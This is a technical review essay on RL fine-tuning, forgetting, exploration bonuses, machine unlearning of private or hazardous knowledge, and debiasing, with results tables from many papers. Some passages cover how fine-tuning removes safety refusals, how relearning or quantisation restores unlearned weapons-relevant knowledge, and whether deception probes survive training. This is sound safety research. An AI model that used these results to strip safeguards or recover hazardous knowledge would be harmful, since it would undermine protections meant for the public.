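In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked within the responses for the source of the improvement. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained with GRPO. The base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on a single try, and the trained model solved 19.3%. They then built a hybrid that compared the two models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. Where these differed, the hybrid took the next token from the trained model. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

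The hybrid borrowed about 4% of its tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%). Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, recovered 35% of the gain.

The change is large when measured in nats, although these numbers make it look small. Any token other than the base model's most likely one has a base probability of at most one half, so each borrowed token adds at least 0.69 nats. An average hybrid response had 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed, which puts it at least 170 nats from the base model. Sparse changes can change all the text that follows them, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

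The experiment supports the ceiling claim in one sense, since the base model wrote 96% of the tokens in those better solutions. But the claim is hard to use, because Zhang and colleagues could not recover most of the gain from the base model alone. Sampling from a sharpened version of its distribution did no better on AIME than always taking its most likely token, and fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later borrowed tokens. The method that worked best needed the trained model to identify where to intervene, and that model doesn't exist yet when someone tests the base model before fine-tuning.

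### How high the anchor sets the ceiling

An anchor does limit how far an ability can rise, but at the usual strengths the limit is too high for tests of the base model to be much use. With a pass-or-fail reward, the anchored optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the base model is a good guide to what the tuned model can do, but at β = 0.1 the tuned model could have a 50% chance of solving a problem that the base model solves once in 22,000 tries. Testing the base model on that problem 256 times would have about a 1% chance of producing even one solution.

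Training seldom gets near this limit, since it can reinforce only the successes that it samples.

### Forgetting and distance

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) is the central study for the retention claim. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them with models trained on the same tasks by supervised fine-tuning. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

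Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. In a further test on the chemistry questions, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off.

Shenfeld and colleagues then built a toy problem on which they could train a small network to convergence. The network first learned to sort images of digits into even and odd and to recognise items of clothing. It was then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. When they plotted how much the network forgot about clothing against KL(reference ‖ policy) on the digits, the results from both training methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained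 96% of the variation, compared with 71% in the language models.

Other measures predicted forgetting in the toy problem less well. The R² was 0.93 for KL(policy ‖ reference), the direction that anchors usually penalise, 0.80 for total variation distance, and between 0.34 and 0.58 for changes in weights or activations. A developer can measure the KL divergence on the new task alone, without knowing which old abilities are at risk. The result is therefore useful if it holds for larger models, but Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether it does.

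Two of their experiments suggest that distance from the base model affects forgetting more than the training method does. In one, they worked out which labels would make the toy network perfectly accurate while moving it as little as possible, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the other, supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning.

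They also explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model without a penalty. It trains on the model's own samples, so with a pass-or-fail reward each update moves the policy towards its successful outputs in their current proportions. They prove that under idealised conditions this process ends at the perfectly accurate policy nearest the starting point. If the network can represent any distribution, that policy is the reference with its wrong answers filtered out. Training with an anchor to the reference leads to the same policy as the anchor's weight approaches zero.

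Even the nearest accurate policy may be far from the reference. For a problem that the reference solves once in 1,000 tries, that policy is 6.9 nats away. A model has to move further to learn something its reference almost never did, so the retention claim is weakest in the cases where the ceiling claim has failed.

### Distance or data

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree that reinforcement learning forgets less but doubt that distance explains it. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on other tasks by 27.8 to 38.5 percentage points, depending on the task it learned. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by at most 3.4 points. In a test of conversation, the same model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to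 zero after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO.

Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.05 in their main runs. Removing it made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned instruction following. So the penalty was not what usually protected old abilities in these runs, and Chen and colleagues credit training on fresh samples from the model. Lai and colleagues (2025), by contrast, credit the way GRPO weights good and bad responses. The other two teams tested that explanation and rejected it, because forgetting stayed low when Shenfeld and colleagues removed the negative weights and when Chen and colleagues used an older algorithm that does not compare responses within a group.

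Across Chen and colleagues' runs, KL(reference ‖ policy) and forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. The table gives some of the results. Self-training means supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct responses, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Training | KL(reference ‖ policy) | Average loss on other tasks, points |
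|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Self-training | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Another model's responses | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | Self-training | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | Another model's responses | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

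GRPO moved the Llama model by 70.6 on the puzzles without lowering its scores on other tasks. The Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after self-training, which moved it by only 3.0. Some of that contrast may come from differences between the tasks, and Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. But even on the same task, self-training moved each model less than training on another model's responses did, and caused slightly more forgetting.

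Self-training poses another problem for the distance account. The starting model's correct responses follow the filtered reference distribution, which is where ideal reinforcement learning ends up according to Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, so training on them should have been nearly harmless. I suspect that a network trained on a few fixed responses per prompt learns those particular responses instead of the distribution they came from, though this may not hold for very large datasets.

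Chen and colleagues found that generating fresh responses at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, which fits that explanation.

The two accounts lead to mostly the same practical advice, since training on a model's own recent samples usually also keeps it close to the reference model. They would differ for a model that trains on its own samples while a reward pushes it away from the reference, but neither team ran that experiment. The closest is a simulation in which Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves. Reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact when the new task was near the model's starting point, but began to damage it as they moved the task further away.

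### Safeguards, tests and probes

A model can lose its safeguards while keeping its abilities. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their other tasks because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour, but they report only an average over five tasks. The 3.4-point average loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could come from a 17-point loss on one safety dataset and no change on the other four tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks do not test refusals. Cho and colleagues' finding that RLVR on mathematics and code left refusals intact is more direct evidence for the retention claim.

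Emergent misalignment is evidence against relying on the argument that abilities stay near the base model's. Harmful answers can become common even when the fine-tuned model diverges only slightly from the base model, and a benchmark of general knowledge might not detect the change.

Developers would also like to keep using their probes after fine-tuning. Probes are small classifiers that read properties such as deception from a model's internal activations. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs keep the same relations to their near neighbours, models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and those trained by supervised learning scored 0.56.

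This is encouraging for probes, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test any. Their measure depends only on how the activations for different paragraphs relate to one another, so it would still give a perfect score if training had rotated all the activations together. Such a rotation could break a probe that reads one fixed direction, though it is unlikely after light training from the same weights. A bigger problem is that the measure was taken on Wikipedia paragraphs, which contain few of the situations in which a deception probe matters. Marks and colleagues' evidence that interpretable features usually survive fine-tuning is more relevant, and a developer can find out whether a given probe still works by retesting it on labelled examples in the tuned model.

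If tests show that the base model can do something dangerous, a model tuned from it by reinforcement learning probably still can, but the tuned model may also pass tests that the base model fails.

### Ways to pay for novelty

An exploration method gives extra reward to unusual responses, so that training samples more of them and can reinforce the ones that work. The methods differ mainly in what they compare a response with to measure how unusual it is.

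Li and colleagues, who proposed the General Exploratory Bonus, prove that earlier bonuses leave the anchored optimum unchanged. This is part of a more general result. They require a bonus to push a response's probability up more strongly the less often earlier policies produced it, and they use the reference model to represent those policies. Under the usual KL penalty, the earlier bonuses push on every response equally, which has no effect. If the KL divergence is taken in the other direction, the push on a response y is π₀(y)/π(y), which favours responses that the reference model already produces often.

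Their own bonus includes a term that offsets the penalty's pull. In the simplest version, the term is minus the policy's average probability on responses drawn from the reference, or −Σ π₀(y) · π(y), so the push on each response is −π₀(y). In the book recommendation example, that is −0.50 for naming a novel, −0.49 for asking a question and −0.01 for an insult. Training pushes the two common responses down hardest, and the probability they lose goes to the insult. The bonus does not distinguish rare good responses from rare bad ones, so the reward has to do that.

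*CDE* instead bases its bonus on surprise under the current policy, and caps the bonus so that it cannot turn a penalty into a reward. A constant bonus left the average score on four mathematics benchmarks at 48.2, the same as plain GRPO, while a bonus that was strong early and then switched off raised it to 50.6. The bonus also kept the model less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, a difference that disappeared under plain GRPO.

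Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty in the model's internal activations. They average the activations over a response to get a vector h, and compute

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = c · I + the sum of h · hᵀ over all responses in the group

Here I is the identity matrix and c is a small positive constant. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other responses share. Suppose c is 1, seven of eight responses have the same vector of length one, and the eighth has a vector of length one at right angles to it. The bonus is then 0.125 for each of the seven and 0.5 for the eighth.

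Tuyls and colleagues multiply the bonus by only 0.01, but it can still have a large effect. When all eight responses are correct, plain GRPO learns nothing from them. With the bonus, their rewards differ slightly, and GRPO magnifies the difference by dividing by the spread. The eighth response is then reinforced as strongly as if it alone had been correct. A small weight on a novelty bonus therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the model. They leave the bonus out when every response is wrong, because including it hurt performance.

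*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of responses instead of single ones. A set's score is its average reward multiplied by its variety, which a language model judges by counting distinct strategies. A wrong response can gain probability if it adds a new strategy to a set that also contains right answers. If a developer instead adds a novelty bonus of at most 0.5 to each response's reward, a wrong response cannot gain probability once the model is right more than half the time.

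### Gains, and how far the models moved

The table compares each method with similar training that lacks its bonus.

| Method | Compares a response with | Reported gain | Measured change in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The reference model | Pass@16 on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.9% to about 62% | Less probable under the reference |
| *CDE* | The current policy | Average mathematics score rose from 48.2 to 50.6 | Entropy fell less during training |
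| Tuyls and colleagues | Other responses in the group | 80 tries on AIME 2024 matched GRPO's 256 | Less probable under the starting model |
| Orney and colleagues | Other strategies in the set | Pass@k rose by up to 20% | More distinct strategies, and earlier branching |

The gains are largest where successes are rare. On ordinary preference tasks, Li and colleagues' bonus raised the win rate against the starting model by only one to three percentage points. The larger gain in the table came from training on 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two tries.

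Several of these results bear on the ceiling claim. Tuyls and colleagues found that plain GRPO fell below the starting model when both had many tries, while training with their bonus matched or improved on the starting model's results. Orney and colleagues found that plain GRPO and GRPO with a simple diversity bonus fell below the base model, in some cases with as few as 32 tries, while their own method kept improving as the number of tries grew. A well-designed exploration bonus can therefore extend what a model can do, but a simple one may not. These models have at most 8 billion parameters and were trained briefly by the standards of frontier developers, and larger runs may extend abilities further.

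The retention claim is harder to judge because the papers measure only part of the distance. A policy's KL divergence from the reference is its average surprisal under the reference minus its own entropy. Tuyls and colleagues show that their bonus raised surprisal, while plain GRPO kept it level or lowered it by concentrating on responses already likely under the starting model. But a bonus for variety should raise entropy too. If surprisal and entropy both rise by 50 nats, the divergence does not change. A model that explores could therefore be no further from its reference than one that has narrowed to a few standard solutions.

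Li and colleagues' figures suggest that their bonus changed responses modestly, at least in wording. The share of distinct two-word sequences in sampled responses was 27.0% without the bonus and between 26.9% and 27.4% with it.

The results described here cover accuracy, preference or variety, but not refusals or other safety behaviour. The experiments also don't include a check for forgetting like Shenfeld and colleagues', although Li and colleagues found that a model trained on general preferences did slightly better at mathematics with the bonus than without it. A developer who adopts one of these bonuses should rerun the old safety tests.

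### The two claims in each regime

With an anchor, the ceiling claim is guaranteed only when β is near 1, well above the usual range. The retention claim holds up better, but mostly because the model trains on its own samples, not because of the anchor. Dropping the anchor therefore weakens this argument less than it weakens the arguments about rare harms or errors in a learned reward. Unanchored models have kept their old abilities well on tasks near what they could already do. There is less reason to expect this on tasks that are new to the base model, where Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that language also drifts more.

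A successful exploration bonus weakens the ceiling claim, because it is meant to make the base model's failures a poor predictor of what the fine-tuned model can't do. The effect on the retention claim depends on how far the bonus moves the model. If the developer caps the bonus and switches it off early, the model may stay about as close to its reference as it would under ordinary training. An uncapped surprisal bonus that outweighs the anchor (λ above β) keeps pushing the model towards improbable text, and none of the evidence on forgetting covers a model that has moved that far.

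Old abilities would be hardest to retain if training rewarded the divergence itself. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right that forgetting grows with distance from the base model, such training would also reward forgetting. Sampling from the current policy might still protect some old abilities for a while, if Chen and colleagues are right about the role of data, though their simulation suggests that this protection weakens with distance.

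Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting on other tasks to how far the model moves from the base model on the task being trained. In split training, rewarding distance on one subject should therefore damage performance on others, unless the penalty on the remaining data prevents it.

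## Unlearning: moving away on some data and staying put on the rest

Developers already use split training for machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular data or knowledge from a trained model without the expense of training a new one. A person may ask them to delete personal data under European or Californian privacy law, a publisher may object to memorised text, or the model may contain information that would help someone build a weapon. The developer collects a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Many methods then push the model away from its original behaviour on the forget set and keep it close to that behaviour on the retain set.

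### The model to aim for

The usual target of unlearning is the model that the developer would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, that model may still get some examples in the forget set right, because it can generalise from the remaining data. For example, a model that never saw a particular film review can usually still tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

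Triantafillou and colleagues also distinguish two tasks that usually go by the same name. Untraining removes the effect of particular examples, such as data a user has withdrawn, and the target is a model trained on everything else. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or ability, of which the forget set is only a sample, and the target is a model that never saw any example of it. A developer who wants to remove knowledge about bioweapons needs unlearning in this sense, and usually can't list every relevant document in the training data. Success in either task means matching the target model, regardless of how far that is from the original.

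Earlier work often asked for distance instead. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2023), a survey, required outputs on the forget set to be "significantly distinct" from the original model's. Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, trained models to minimise

α · KL(original ‖ new) on the retain set − KL(original ‖ new) on the forget set

where α sets how much the retain set counts.

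Suppose a model has memorised that an invented author writes historical fiction, and a question asks it to pick the author's genre from four options. A model that had never read about the author would have to guess. The table gives three models' answers, their distance from the original model in Chen and Yang's order, and their distance from the target, KL(target ‖ model). Both distances are in nats.

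| | Historical fiction | Romance | Each of the other two | From the original | From the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2.08 |
| Target, which never saw the author | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.22 | 0 |
| Overshot | 0.01% | 99.97% | 0.01% | 8.95 | 5.52 |

The target is 1.22 nats from the original, but a distance reward keeps increasing past that point. The overshot model earns seven times as much reward as the target would and ends up further from the target than the original was. It also gives a confident false answer, for which a model with no information about the author would have no basis.

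Chen and Yang's results include an overshoot of this kind. They trained a small T5 model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and then deleted 0.5% of the reviews. The original model classified all the deleted reviews correctly, a model retrained without them got 92.5% right, and the unlearned model got 65.7% right. When they deleted 10% of the reviews, the retrained model got 90.2% right and the unlearned model got 57.2%. They count a lower score on deleted data as better, but someone could use such a gap to work out which reviews the developer had deleted.

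The method did well on every other reported measure. Its accuracy on test reviews was 93.0%, compared with 92.8% for the retrained model, and unlearning took 20 minutes instead of the nearly two hours needed for retraining. The full objective also trained the model on the retained labels and against the deleted text, so the KL reward may not be the only cause of the overshoot.

### A push that never fades, and one that does

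Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the usual training objective to lower the log-probability of each text in the forget set. On memorised text, this is almost the same as rewarding KL(original ‖ new), because the original model gives the memorised text nearly all the probability. The divergence is then close to −ln π(y), where π(y) is the new model's probability of the text.

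Neither reward has an upper limit, so making the text less likely always increases the reward. A larger α slows this but doesn't create a stopping point, as long as the network can keep moving away from the base model on the forget set with limited damage to its performance on the retain set.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this lack of a limit for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which a model soon loses its general usefulness and writes gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse answer. Both methods push down the log-probability of a forget-set text y, and they differ in the weight on that push:

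- gradient ascent: 1
- NPO: 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), where ρ = π(y)/π₀(y)

Here π₀ is the original model, and β controls how soon the push fades. Both weights start at 1. If the text's probability falls to a hundredth of its original value, the weight under gradient ascent is still 1, while under NPO with β = 1 it is 2 · 0.01/1.01, or about 0.02. With β = 0.1 the NPO weight is still 0.77, but long texts can reach small weights even at this β. If each of 50 tokens becomes half as likely, the weight is 0.06.

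For a simple classifier with nearly unrelated examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 therefore multiplies the distance by about ten under gradient ascent, while under NPO it adds only about as much as going from 100 steps to 1,000 did. NPO gives a developer much more time to stop near the target, but its loss is still lowest when the forgotten text has a probability of zero, so minimizing the loss doesn't lead to the target.

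Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO measures progress from the original model. Suppose the original gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and a retrained model would give each 0.005. NPO's weight depends only on the ratio to the original, so it treats the two answers as equally forgotten once both have fallen a hundredfold, to 0.009 and 0.0001. The first is still more likely than it would be under the retrained model, and the second is 50 times less likely. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length. On the answers the original had memorised best, it came closer to a retrained model than NPO did.

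### Two hundred invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that researchers have used to compare most of these methods. It contains 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, all generated by GPT-4. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 200, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because these authors appear in no other training data, the developer can produce the target model with little compute, by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

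The benchmark reports two scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the unlearned model and the target model favour true answers over false ones on the forget set. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference between the models, which doesn't show that they behave alike. Model utility combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, and is very low if any one of them is near zero.

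None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked. When the task was to forget two authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors, some models reached that threshold but had become useless. Models began to write gibberish after as few as two passes through the forget set, even when the objective also included retain data. A Llama-2-7B model trained with gradient ascent and a KL penalty on the retain set ended its answer to a forget-set question with "running running running". The KL penalty kept the model close to the original only on retained text.

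Unlearning did more damage to subjects closer to the forget set. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget ten invented authors using gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, its answers about the other invented authors soon deteriorated. Its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its knowledge of general facts hardly changed.

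Zhang and colleagues tracked forget quality at each update on the same benchmark. With two authors to forget, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then fell steeply. After that, each further move away from the original made the model easier to distinguish from one that had never seen the authors. The KL divergence on the forget set grew explosively under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers probably shouldn't maximise this divergence, and name Chen and Yang's method as one that does.

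With 20 authors to forget, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that passed the forget-quality threshold and kept most of the model's utility. After some tuning, it also passed with 90% of the authors to forget. Up to a point, giving the retain set more weight improved both forgetting and utility. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain set preserves grammar and the usual form of an answer. That would explain the result, because a retrained model also answers in fluent sentences and gets only the facts wrong.

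*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that NPO still reduced model utility by 17% on average across the three forget sets.

### Methods that choose a destination

Later methods limit how hard training pushes the model away from its old replies, or give it something to move towards. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) traces the failures of gradient difference to weights and gradients that can grow uncontrollably, and bounds them by passing the trainable weights through a sine function. It improved the trade-off between forgetting and retaining by up to eleven orders of magnitude. This is less impressive than it sounds, because forget quality is a p-value and failed models often score below one in a billion. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can never exceed 0.69 nats. It also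 trains the model towards a chosen reply as well as away from the old one.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) compares methods that only push the model away with methods that give it a target to move toward. The table gives its results for Llama-3.1-8B with 20 authors to forget. Every method in the table also used a KL penalty on the retain set. Higher is better in both columns.

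| Training on the forget set | Model utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 54.4 | 1.9 |
| NPO | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| Towards "I don't know" | 21.7 | 55.8 |
| Towards maximum uncertainty | 74.4 | 43.0 |
| Attention smoothing | 71.8 | 77.0 |

Training a model towards a specific target helps only if the target is a good one. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that models trained to say "I don't know" about the forget set also gave that answer to common-sense questions, and in this comparison that training reduced utility far more than NPO did. Attention smoothing, which trains the model towards a version of itself whose attention is spread more evenly across words, gave the best balance between forgetting and utility.

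By 2026, the best methods came much closer than the first ones to matching the retrained model on this benchmark. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes a method that chooses its steps using an estimate of the loss's curvature, and reports that it achieves the highest forget quality yet while preserving utility. But forgetting invented authors is a relatively easy form of untraining, because the model learned about them in one short round of fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining is probably harder to isolate.

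### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, is the usual test of whether a model has lost knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

Much unlearning work changes a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) moves activations on hazardous text towards a random target and keeps those on retained text near their original values. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the MMLU score by less than one point.

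These scores leave out harmless questions that resemble the forgotten material, so the forgetting may not be as close to perfectly selective as it looks. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions by placing a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the MMLU answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. RA² is the paper's own method.

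| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Gradient difference | 29.1 | 53.1 | 34.3 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

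Gradient ascent destroyed the model along with the knowledge it was meant to remove. RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by less than two points, but after a WMDP question the model did little better than chance. On Qwen3-8B, RMU lowered the MMLU score itself by almost 16 points. In one example, an RMU-trained model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the same question followed a harmless preface that mentioned biosecurity, the model replied "This is a saaaa".

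Ling and colleagues think such failures arise when training pushes the activations for hazardous text into a region that ordinary text never reaches. Later layers can't process these activations properly, and harmless prompts with similar words end up there too. RA² instead pulls each activation towards the nearest few of 5,000 reference points built from the model's activations on retained text.

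They then reversed the sign of this pull, so that training pushed activations away from the reference points, and left the rest of the method as it was:

| | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards retained text | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Push away from retained text | 29.5 | 57.1 | 24.0 |

The two versions forgot equally well, and the one that pushed away scored slightly higher on ordinary MMLU. A developer who looked only at those two results might prefer it, although it could no longer answer a harmless question after a hazardous one. This comparison concerns distances between activations, not KL divergence, but it is the most direct evidence that training a model to move away from something works less well than training it toward a chosen target.

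The researchers also compared their models with one whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data, which is close to the proper target for unlearning. On a t-SNE map of the models' answer probabilities, RA² lay nearest to the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. t-SNE can distort large distances, so the map supports the claim only weakly. RA² still lost about a quarter of Zephyr's accuracy on questions that followed a hazardous one.

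Results for the same method can differ widely between papers. *Unlearning That Lasts* presents its method as preserving utility, but in Ling and colleagues' tests the method lowered Zephyr's MMLU score to 24.0%. They compared methods at a similar strength of forgetting, which may not have suited this one.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

A model may stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the information. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this by making models unlearn facts about invented authors, then fine-tuning them on the forget set again. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers recovered the facts quickly. Models that had unlearned through the paper's own method took longer, but not as long as a model retrained without the forget set. The retrained model is the right comparison because it has to learn the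 facts from the fine-tuning data.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran a similar attack on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. With a fixed amount of further training, the RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP, and a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Both recovered about all the accuracy they had lost. Unlearning had cut accuracy by 48% for RMU and 54% for Adaptive-RMU, relative to the original model. If the 55% cut under gradient ascent brought the model down to guessing, which scores 25% on WMDP's four-choice questions, the original must have scored about 56%, so the two losses were about 27 and 30 points.

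The versions trained with gradient ascent and gradient difference relearned almost nothing, but only because so little of the model still worked. Resistance to relearning is good evidence of forgetting only if the model can still do other things.

These attacks don't distinguish knowledge that was still in the weights from knowledge that the further training taught. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's stricter test. The developer makes the model unlearn the whole forget set, fine-tunes it on 80% of that set, and measures recovery on the remaining 20%, choosing the two parts so that one reveals as little as possible about the other. Recovery on the 20% then comes mostly from knowledge that the model had kept.

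Ataee and Triantafillou also list many earlier studies in which unlearned knowledge came back after fine-tuning on harmless text, on similar facts or on the retain set alone. In one case, a single fine-tuning step was enough. Storing the weights at lower precision, which developers routinely do to save memory, can also restore the knowledge. RA² did better on this test, and its score on hazardous biology stayed at about 29% when Ling and colleagues reduced the weights to four bits.

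Most current methods suppress knowledge more than they erase it, however far they move the model's outputs on the forget set. This matters most when other people can change the weights, as they can with open-weight models and fine-tuning services. Redirecting activations at run time does not protect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the original weights can leave out the redirection.

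### What the retain set leaves out

The penalty in a split objective protects only what the retain set covers, but it protects that very well. When Ling and colleagues removed the retain penalty from RA², Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 56.6% to 26.8%. With the penalty in place, the remaining damage was on questions close to hazardous biology, which seldom resemble the general encyclopaedia articles that made up the retain set.

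Ataee and Triantafillou measured the same pattern with RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's perplexity did not change on general text, but it rose about a hundredfold on harmless text from the same fields as the forget set. Accuracy fell by 48% of its original value on hazardous questions and by 28% on ordinary questions in virology, college biology and computer security. Adaptive-RMU was barely selective, since accuracy fell by 54% on the hazardous questions and 49% on the ordinary ones.

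Standard tests can miss this damage because they leave out the same material as the retain set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers often build forget and retain sets that hardly overlap, which makes unlearning look better than it is. Real subjects overlap more. For example, a question about Botox for migraine involves a toxin that is also relevant to bioweapons. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research in which words from the forget set came to act like a hidden trigger, spoiling answers to harmless questions that contained them. Adding random noise during training on the retain set reduced the problem considerably.

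Any list of nearby subjects is unlikely to be complete, so *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a second model to write valid questions that the unlearned model answers badly. The reward is largest when the answer is gibberish. This method can find losses that fixed benchmarks miss, but only after unlearning has caused them.

Safeguards can disappear in the same way. Mushtaq and colleagues, cited earlier, removed refusals on general safety topics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then repeated the experiment with a retain set that included examples of refusals in the other areas. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model refused in each area and its accuracy on MMLU.

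| | Original | After removal | After removal, with refusals in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals (the target) | 98 | 18 | 16 |
| Cybersecurity refusals | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Bias refusals | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Toxicity refusals | 100 | 71 | 83 |
| MMLU | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

The model lost most of its refusals on cybersecurity and more than a third of those on bias, but a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that almost nothing else had changed. The MMLU score stayed steady partly because Mushtaq and colleagues accepted only versions that had lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU subjects. This strengthens the warning against checking only MMLU, since developers often select models this way. In a Mistral model, refusals on bias similarly fell from 96.5% to 39.5%, while MMLU fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%.

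Covering the affected areas in the retain set helped, but it restored only about half of the Qwen model's lost refusals on cybersecurity and a fifth of those on bias. The retain set taught refusals through individual examples. A KL penalty on the same data, which worked better for Azarbal and colleagues, might have preserved more refusals. But someone would still have had to know in advance that removing refusals on one subject would endanger refusals on bias.

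## Debiasing: when the base model is not trusted in the first place

Here, a model is biased if its outputs depend on a social group or a superficial cue when they shouldn't. It might assume that a nurse is a woman, or pick an answer because it shares words with the question. Models learn many such biases in pretraining. A developer who tries to remove one doesn't trust the base model in at least that respect, and an anchor to the base model would help preserve the bias.

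*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that bias can reach the tuned model through both its starting weights and the KL penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty passes on bias even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With two possible answers and a penalty weight β of 1, the optimal model under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times the share of people who prefer it.

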